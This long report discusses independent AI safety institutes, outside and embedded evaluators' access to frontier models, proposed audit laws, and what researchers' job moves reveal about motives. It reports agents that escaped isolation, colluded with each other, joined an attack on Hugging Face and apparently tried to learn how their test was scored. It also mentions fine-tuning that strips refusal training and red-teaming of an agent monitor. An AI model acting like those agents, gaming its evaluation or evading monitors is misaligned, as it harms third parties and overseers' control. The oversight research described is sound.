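Critics also argue that independent institutes can't compete for staff. Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting was somewhat limited by its fundraising, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Resolution offers well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, but admits that it can't match shares in a frontier company. Redwood paid its chief scientist $314,922 in 2024, a high salary by most standards outside AI companies.

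Part of the reason to work at an independent institute is that it doesn't give researchers shares. A researcher whose wealth doesn't depend on a company's value can publish bad news about that company without losing money. But institutes must rely on people who care enough about the work to give up a fortune, and there may not be many of them at the top of the field.

There seem to be plenty of good applicants below that level. The blogger Zvi, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support (Zvi, 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*). Forethought also believed it might find more people worth hiring than it could afford. Experienced leaders are much scarcer. Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may worsen this shortage by recruiting the same people as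 everyone else, and they don't plan to train beginners. If other large institutes do the same, the smaller ones will have to train the next generation, and companies can then outbid all the institutes for the best of those trainees.

The more serious objection is that companies can ignore what outsiders discover. An institute that only publishes papers depends on a company's busy staff to read them, believe them and use compute to test the ideas. Resolution's founders concede that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train frontier models. They hope to do better by using AI to automate much of the research and by working at a larger scale, but they are not confident this will succeed in time.

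Methods for testing and policy have spread more widely than theory. Control is one example. METR also developed an early version of the idea that companies should tie their safeguards to their models' measured abilities, and many developers now have policies based on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best known, but METR could not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

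## What outside researchers can see and run

An independent institute can choose its own questions, but it often needs a frontier company's permission to answer them, because the company holds the models and the records of how it trained and tested them. Access, meaning what a company lets outsiders see or do, ranges from using an ordinary subscription to working in the company's office.

### What each level of access can show

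Anyone with an account can send questions to a released model and study its answers. Auditors call this black-box access because they see only what goes in and what comes out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on it. The paper argues that such tests can reveal a failure but can't prove that none exists. A model that refuses a thousand requests for bomb-making instructions might still answer the next one. Testers also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter around it, so they may mistake a well-guarded model for an incapable one.

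*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want to add to black-box tests, not replace them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Companies use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have almost completely undone this training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. A tester who can fine-tune a model can therefore find out what it could do without its safeguards, such as how much it would help with a cyberattack. She needs to know this to judge how dangerous a stolen copy would be, but it doesn't show how the released version behaves with its safeguards on.

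A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the values it computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of access to these with a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for flattery by comparing conversations. If she can also see the activations, she can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations she hasn't tested. But these methods are imperfect, and a better program might succeed. Access to the weights also doesn't show her what the company's own tests found or how it plans to use the model.

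Access to unreleased models lets outsiders report a danger while the company can still change its plans. It can also cover models that only the company's staff use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside those companies. Its researchers could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Tests of unreleased models can become outdated because a company may change a model substantially before releasing it.

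Internal records and conversations with staff help answer questions about the company itself, such as whether it ran the tests it claims and what they found. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Someone with only the public version could not have judged whether the missing passages changed the argument. METR still had to trust that Anthropic had shown it everything relevant.

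In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits by how much they rely on this trust. Their four levels run from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception. They place the best current work, including METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, at the lowest level, and think the top two are not yet feasible.

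Better access also can't make up for weak methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very difficult to make sure that we can learn much from the results about anything beyond the test's specific settings.

Evaluators receive a mixture of access to the model and information about it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three standard combinations. They wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

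| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries only | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals | Substantial, such as how well the safety filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | Full view of the internals and custom fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A release decision that depends on the outside results |

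### How companies control access

Companies decide which outside researchers to invite. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the company could strongly influence when they tested, what they examined and what they published. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly over its limits on publishing, now works at an institute that studies AI audits, and some of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo. Brundage and his co-authors would benefit from more auditing, but several of them have also worked directly with the companies.

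Outside testers may also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Companies have a reason to keep the period short, since longer testing could delay a launch.

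Companies can also restrict researchers they never invited. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that the terms of use for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini prohibited researchers from bypassing the models' safeguards, even to assess threats to American national security. Companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws.

Companies and outside researchers conflict most directly over publication. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, the four companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR could therefore state its conclusions freely, but readers might not see all the evidence for them.

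The fear of leaks is reasonable. Someone who can see the probabilities a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out parts of its design, and evaluators who work with several companies could carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies also regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who may be more likely than an auditor to pass on secrets. They suggest running outsiders' experiments on the company's own servers, so that the model's weights never leave, or giving evaluators a secure room on site. International inspectors already make similar visits to nuclear facilities. These measures can protect a company's secrets, but they don't give it a reason to welcome embarrassing findings, even when those findings reveal no secrets.

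### Legal protection for outside testers

In 2024, researchers proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by AI companies not to ban or sue anyone who tests their models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers who made the proposal reviewed the policies of seven leading companies and found that none offered comprehensive protection. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software have more protection, partly because many companies have made such promises and the US Department of Justice has adopted safeguards for them.

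Someone has to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, because a criminal who gets round a model's safeguards can also claim to be testing it. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established practice, and they want someone to remain liable for any harm. If the protection is only a company's promise, the company decides whether a tester has met the conditions, whereas a law would let a court decide.

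A safe harbour would mainly help people who test released models. It would not oblige a company to show anyone an unreleased model or its records, or protect employees who talk to outsiders. Two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and evaluators who have permission to interview staff will learn little from people who fear for their jobs.

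### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic has said that a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier systems. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. They argue that some dangers, such as deception, appear only in strong models, and that some safety methods work only on those models. Others argue that researchers can do most safety work with theory and weaker models, so building stronger models adds danger but little knowledge about how to control it.

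A 2026 analysis compared these views with 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. It used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge how much the main result of each had depended on a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a verdict on 477 of them.

| What the main result required | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or a model behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
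| A weaker model was enough, but stronger ones improved the work | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 results required a frontier model, which counts heavily against the companies' claim in its strongest form. But stronger models often helped, especially with the most influential work. Most of the work on evaluation benefited from them, while none of the 43 theory papers relied on them. Frontier models were necessary most often in research on control and monitoring, at 8.9 percent, probably because a model too weak to evade a safeguard can't test it properly.

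The AI's labels are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with five, and the other five differed by only one step. None of the ten was in the frontier category, so the check barely tests the most important number. In a separate trial, the AI put only 5 of 100 papers in that category even when its instructions favoured the companies' view.

The record shows that outsiders can do a great deal of useful research with weaker models. Even with better labels, it would not show what they would have discovered with better access, because researchers without a frontier model write papers that don't need one, and the companies don't publish everything they learn from their own models.

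Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial substitute because outsiders can study and alter their internals without permission. What they learn sometimes applies to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the 2026 analysis, 72 percent of the most-cited papers with known models used both open and closed ones, and 13 percent used only open ones. An open model is often good enough for developing a method, but studying one can't reveal whether OpenAI's monitoring works or what Anthropic left out of a report.

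Companies may have another advantage if AI systems can do safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a study of automated alignment researchers that covered ten target failures and included ideas from 28 human researchers. Anthropic urged caution about comparing the AI researchers with the human ones, so the study is weak evidence that AI systems can replace people in this work. But if they become good at it, a company could run thousands of copies of its best unreleased model. An institute that also planned to use AI researchers, such as Resolution, would have to rely on models that companies were willing to sell or lend.

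### Evaluators inside the companies

In August METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how their test was scored. Nobody could have discovered this by questioning a released model, because it required internal records of what the agents had done and how they had reasoned.

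OpenAI agreed to this investigation after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A company may be less willing to open its records when nobody outside knows about an incident. METR's August report covered one incident. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

On 12 September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.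 Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object without revealing the removed information.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR. It plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

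Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew their voluntary arrangement, whereas a regulator chooses a bank's examiners and the bank can't dismiss them over their conclusions. Because METR refuses payment, it at least wouldn't lose fees by publishing bad news, though it could lose access.

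Accenture, the consulting firm, is in a weaker position to criticise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. According to Clubic, Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. An open letter from a group of evaluators goes further, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture clearly fails that test, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. It may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than METR does.

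OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
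- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training and find faults.

OpenAI will give the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than most outsiders have ever had, but it isn't what Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo,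 Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which show how this could matter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what. But OpenAI can't demand the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and this protects a team that will spend four months inside the company.

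OpenAI chose all four groups. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to judge a company that might buy it.

The embedded evaluations have not yet produced enough results to show how well the promises work. METR has continued to publish reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October, it also described how one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. The exercise was narrower than an embedded assessment, but outsiders were able to test a safeguard that OpenAI was relying on and publicly report that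 it had flaws.

### Audits required by law

A law could make outside scrutiny compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would create licensed bodies to judge whether companies' safety rules keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill and point to Anthropic's break-ins at three outside companies. Anthropic found these only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and no independent body would have discovered them if Anthropic had kept quiet. A licensed auditor might have found them, but only with regular access to internal records, because testing the released models would not have been enough.

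If audits were compulsory, a company could no longer respond to criticism by going without an auditor, but it might still be able to choose a friendlier one. Freedman and Hadfield want the law to create a market for verification, which suggests that companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

Financial auditing already works this way, and Brundage and colleagues see the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. The danger could be worse in AI, because there are so few frontier companies that an auditor that lost OpenAI or Anthropic would have trouble replacing it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company. They also propose standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that can withdraw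 an auditor's accreditation.

They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, a public body could collect a fee from every frontier company and assign the auditors. The companies would still bear the cost, but they couldn't choose or dismiss their auditors.

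## What it shows when a safety researcher joins or leaves a large company

A single decision to join or leave a large company is not enough to show a safety researcher's motives, because people change jobs for many reasons. Many people conclude that a researcher who leaves a laboratory with a public mission for a large commercial firm cares more about pay or prestige than about safety. They tend to think the opposite of someone who resigns from a large firm and warns about AI. Either conclusion may be right in a particular case.

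### How much one decision can reveal

Economists have a theory for a similar problem, called costly signalling, which Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and any applicant can claim to be able. Spence showed that a degree can separate able applicants from the rest even if students learn nothing useful, provided that studying takes able people less effort. If the difference in effort is large enough, only able people will find the degree worth getting.

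Turning down money can be the same kind of signal. Anyone can say that safety comes first, but refusing a million dollars is easier for someone who mainly wants AI to go well than for someone who mainly wants to be rich, so the refusal is better evidence than the statement. However, a decision is evidence of a motive only to the extent that people with that motive are more likely to make it than people without it. If both groups accept an offer equally often, accepting it is not evidence of either motive, however large the salary.

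As an example with invented numbers, suppose we think the odds are 3 to 1 that a researcher puts safety first, a probability of 75 percent. A large firm makes her an ordinary offer, which 30 percent of people who put safety first would accept, compared with 60 percent of others. If she accepts, the odds become 3 × 30 to 1 × 60, or 3 to 2, and the probability falls to 60 percent.

Now suppose the firm offers far more. People who put safety first still refuse 70 percent of the time, but others refuse only 10 percent of the time. If she refuses, the odds that she puts safety first become 3 × 70 to 1 × 10, or 21 to 1, which raises the probability to about 95 percent. The table gives all four outcomes.

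| Her decision (illustrative) | Rate among people who put safety first | Rate among others | Probability that she puts safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the ordinary offer | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Refuses the ordinary offer | 70% | 40% | 84% |
| Accepts the far higher offer | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Refuses the far higher offer | 70% | 10% | 95% |

On these numbers, a researcher who accepts the ordinary offer still probably puts safety first. This result depends on the assumed acceptance rates, which nobody has measured. If people who put safety first accepted 55 percent of ordinary offers, an acceptance would lower the probability that the researcher is one of them only to 73 percent. Someone who assumes that such people almost never join large firms will treat any acceptance as strong evidence that the researcher doesn't put safety first, but that conclusion comes mostly from the assumption.

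### The offers of December 2015

OpenAI's launch is a useful test because the founders' emails record some of the sums involved. On the day of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference. Altman thought the mission motivated all the recruits, but he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year as "a good signal" that OpenAI would take care of them.

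*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also contains Brockman's February 2016 summary of pay. OpenAI first offered the founding researchers $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 and asked each researcher to promise to ignore all counteroffers. They also received stock in Y Combinator. Brockman treated 0.12 percent of that stock as equal to a $125,000 bonus, so the founders' 0.25 percent would have been worth about $260,000. He expected that no one would be able to sell it for eight years.

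The summary includes what three of the researchers earned elsewhere or could have earned.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | Compared with OpenAI's $275,000 salary | Compared with salary and stock, about $535,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 at DeepMind | $25,000 less | $285,000 less |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $490,000 more | $230,000 more |
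| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million at Facebook | $975,000 more | $715,000 more |

Schulman doesn't seem to have given up any money by choosing OpenAI. He thought he could easily get DeepMind to pay $300,000, but that was well below the combined value of OpenAI's salary and stock. DeepMind may have offered him more after the launch, and the emails don't record how large the counteroffers were or how many people received one.

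Zaremba's choice is much closer to the last row of the first table. But his offer was only verbal, and Brockman noted there was no "concrete letter". If it was firm, Zaremba turned down more than twice what OpenAI was paying him. This is good evidence that he wanted something more than money, but not that he wanted safety. He may have wanted to help found a laboratory, to work with Sutskever, or to publish freely. To separate these motives from concern about safety, we would need to see him choose between two jobs that differed only in how safely the employer built AI.

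OpenAI's raise was sensible management, but it also made the refusals less informative, because each extra dollar reduced what a recruit gave up by staying. Drafts of the launch announcement had said that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but four days later the pay was considerably higher. The published version says only that the work is difficult.

OpenAI soon paid the most sought-after people much more. In 2018 the New York Times reported, citing the nonprofit's tax filing, that it had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Goodfellow received more than $800,000, although he had joined only in March. Google had been paying him $765,000 for a full year, so he may have lost nothing by moving. Sutskever told the newspaper that he had turned down offers several times as large as his pay at OpenAI, so by his own account he gave up money, though he was still very well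 paid.

The researchers who joined in 2015 could not have known that some of them would later own shares worth billions, because the nonprofit had no shares to give. Their later wealth affects what we can infer from their decisions to stay after 2019, but it doesn't reduce what they gave up when they joined.

A refusal may also not last, so it is risky to draw firm conclusions from it about a person's motives. Andrew Tulloch, a Facebook engineer, was "very close to saying yes" to OpenAI in February 2016, but he worried about the pay cut and stayed at Facebook. By 2025 he had co-founded Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that August that he had turned down a package from Meta, Facebook's parent, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed the description. He joined Meta in October, for what Thinking Machines called personal reasons.

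### Why a worried researcher might join a company

Someone who fears advanced AI may join a company that builds it to influence decisions, to get safety methods adopted, or to use better tools. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research addresses the first two reasons in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is in a great hurry and doesn't take misaligned AI seriously, but employs ten people who do. He writes that ten is "much better than zero". The ten can gather evidence of danger, install safeguards and do alignment research. They have little influence within the company, so their safeguards must use few resources and must not make anyone else's work harder.

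If Shlegeris is right, a safety researcher may do the most good at the least careful company. In a reply below the essay, apparently also by Shlegeris, the writer says he usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. But the public is probably more suspicious of a researcher who joins a company with a bad reputation than of one who joins Anthropic.

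Several readers doubted that the ten could achieve much. One, who drew on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" the group could do without making someone's workflow harder, though he accepted that it could probably check records of how staff use AI inside the company without slowing many people down. He also rejected Shlegeris's guess that the group might get 3 percent of the company's compute. He suggested 0.3 percent, because ten people would be only 1 percent of 1,000 researchers and the company would value their work less than other research. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team supports his doubts about compute. Other readers warned that the company could keep information from the group, stop hiring people like them, or run its most dangerous project through a few trusted employees.

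*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), by the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, puts more weight on tools, pointing out that insiders may have stronger models, more compute, more information and better collaborators. Insiders who write safety rules can also talk to the staff who will have to follow them. Outsiders lack this advantage, and companies can ignore their findings.

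80,000 Hours recommends roles in alignment, information security and safety policy at frontier AI companies. It tells readers to avoid most other work there, including marketing, fundraising and making models more powerful, unless they trust the leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed. It also thinks the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) said they revised the article because events of the previous year had made them more concerned about working for these companies. 80,000 Hours also discloses in the article that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

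Joe Carlsmith gave one of the fullest personal accounts when he moved to Anthropic in late 2025. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about how AI might seize power. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the work, and he wanted to see up close the industry he had written about from a distance and to work with people who might put his ideas into practice.

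He raised a serious objection to his own job. An AI that takes over the world will probably have disobeyed its instructions, so better instructions may not prevent the takeover. He replied that some danger comes from systems that do exactly what a flawed document tells them, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be unclear in important cases. He added that a good document could make it harder for a person to use the AI to seize power.

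Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thought the kind of technology it builds had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them build it. One reader wrote that his essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suspected him of rationalising. Another thought he simply weighed the objections differently. His reasoning may be mistaken, but it would be badly wrong to take his move as a sign that he didn't worry about AI.

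The large company a safety researcher joins need not be a frontier company. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software firm, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities need safety staff too. A model that is safe in a laboratory may do harm once a bank connects it to customers' accounts. Airlines have their own safety departments for similar reasons, even though they don't build their aircraft. Someone who leaves an alignment institute for a bank may still be doing safety work, though that work will do little to reduce the danger of superintelligence.

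### Faster progress, borrowed credibility and changing views

The main objection to working at a frontier company is that the work speeds up AI. 80,000 Hours considers this objection very powerful, because most jobs at these companies help build more capable systems sooner. Alignment research can also have this effect. Training with human feedback, for example, made chatbots useful enough to attract customers and investment.

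An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours tried to estimate how much one person matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2021, so one more would increase the total by 1/6,000. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person could learn from such work would probably outweigh the effect of that increase. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to excuse almost anything. It also rejects the claim that someone else would do the job anyway. A company hires the applicant it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have.

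Anyone who excuses capabilities work on the grounds that one person makes little difference should apply the same reasoning to safety work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against joining, says that one extra researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds of solving alignment much, and that a contract may forbid employees from taking an important alignment discovery outside the company. The safety field is much smaller than AI as a whole, so one person makes up a larger share of it. Even so, a researcher who believes that she will make no difference to the race but a large difference to its safety should be suspicious of that belief because it is convenient.

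Companies also gain credibility from the people they hire. If a well-known critic joins, the public may assume that he has looked inside and approves. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent this. He said he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he did not endorse everything it had done, and he thought it had "a serious chance" of playing an important role in human extinction. Most people who hear that he works there will never read those reservations. Bilal Chughtai, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also worried that a company could use its safety staff's work to look more responsible than it is.

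The third objection is that a job can change what a person believes. Colleagues influence each other, and most people who work at a company already believe in it. Pay matters too. 80,000 Hours describes "golden handcuffs", a salary and shares so good that some people stay longer than they think they should. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million in her employer's shares and expects a six-month pause to cut their value by a quarter. She may still recommend the pause, but the expected loss of $500,000 gives her a reason to find the case for it slightly less convincing.

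Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic. He promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value, and he acknowledged that some risk of bias remained. A LessWrong commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he felt comfortable taking the shares, and argued that someone whose work could show that more training is unsafe should make sure he won't lose huge sums by saying so. Altman's 2015 pay scheme followed the same logic. Carlsmith's promise is a weaker protection because it depends on his noticing his own bias.

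His other precautions are easier to check. He had published his main views before he joined, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs its approval only for what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he said he would consider it a strong reason to leave if this arrangement failed. He declined to promise that his views would not change, which is reasonable because he joined partly to learn. But if they move towards his colleagues' views, readers won't know whether he learned something or just absorbed the company's opinions.

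### What researchers said and what they did next

A person's stated reasons are more believable if her later conduct fits them. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Goodfellow left it for Google and Karpathy left for Tesla. Neither is a good example of a researcher abandoning a mission for money, though both are easy to cite as one.

Goodfellow studied how small changes to an image can fool an AI system, a safety problem he could work on at either place. When OpenAI was recruiting him in 2016, he told Brockman that money wasn't his main concern, but that the San Francisco area was expensive and he wanted to be able to buy a house. He later worked at Apple. According to press reports, he left in 2022 because he disagreed with its return-to-office rule. He then joined DeepMind. House prices and office rules influence many careers, and we can't infer much from either about what someone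 thinks of AI's dangers.

Seven months after Karpathy left OpenAI for Tesla, he emailed Musk a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla. He evidently still cared about OpenAI's future and who would build AGI. He may have been right that only a company with large revenue could compete with Google, or working at Tesla may have influenced his view. We can't tell which from the email. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left again a year later.

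Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. Many people took this as a protest, but he said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He has often warned publicly about those dangers since then. These warnings are better evidence of his concern than his resignation, which was not a costly signal in Spence's sense. He could easily afford to leave because he was near the end of his career and had sold his company to Google a decade earlier.

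Brundage's later conduct also fits his stated reasons. After leaving OpenAI in 2024 over its limits on publishing, he published proposals for auditing companies like it. Yet even well-informed people disagree about whether he left over safety. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, one person listed him among those who had used their departure to criticise OpenAI, and another replied that his stated reasons didn't include safety policies. A former OpenAI employee said there that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant factor in leaving, but its safety policies had not, a distinction that an outsider would miss.

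In what appears to be his reply, Shlegeris said he had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't careful enough. Most had not left in protest, and most had not criticised the company afterwards. They found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. The public accounts by Leike, Coxon and Robinson are therefore probably not typical.

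Irving has worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, then at AISI, and now at Resolution. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report on an interview in the British press, he moved to AISI, a government institute, because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI. He thinks most people at the companies mean well, but that market forces keep pushing them to put speed ahead of caution. He estimates a 50 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, a figure he got by taking the middle of a range from 10 to 90 percent.

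Irving's research has changed less than his employers have. In 2018, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, published *AI safety via debate*, a proposal for two AI systems to argue so that a human judge could spot false claims she would otherwise miss. All three feared that advanced AI might escape control, but they ended up in very different kinds of organisation. Irving went on to lead research at a public body and then at a nonprofit, Amodei founded a company that competes with OpenAI, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

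Christiano's path is the hardest to describe as joining or leaving. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has advised the American government. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew, and in 2024 he became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and on its Safety and Security Committee. He is one of the directors who serve only the nonprofit, and he may observe the company's board but has no vote there.

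Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

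By that standard, his appointment is not yet evidence of anything about OpenAI. If the committee delays a profitable launch because of a danger he helped to identify, his reason for joining will look sound. If it approves every launch without publishing its reasons, outsiders won't know whether the models were safe or the other members outvoted him. Meanwhile, his presence on the committee will reassure some people, regardless of what he wrote about endorsement.

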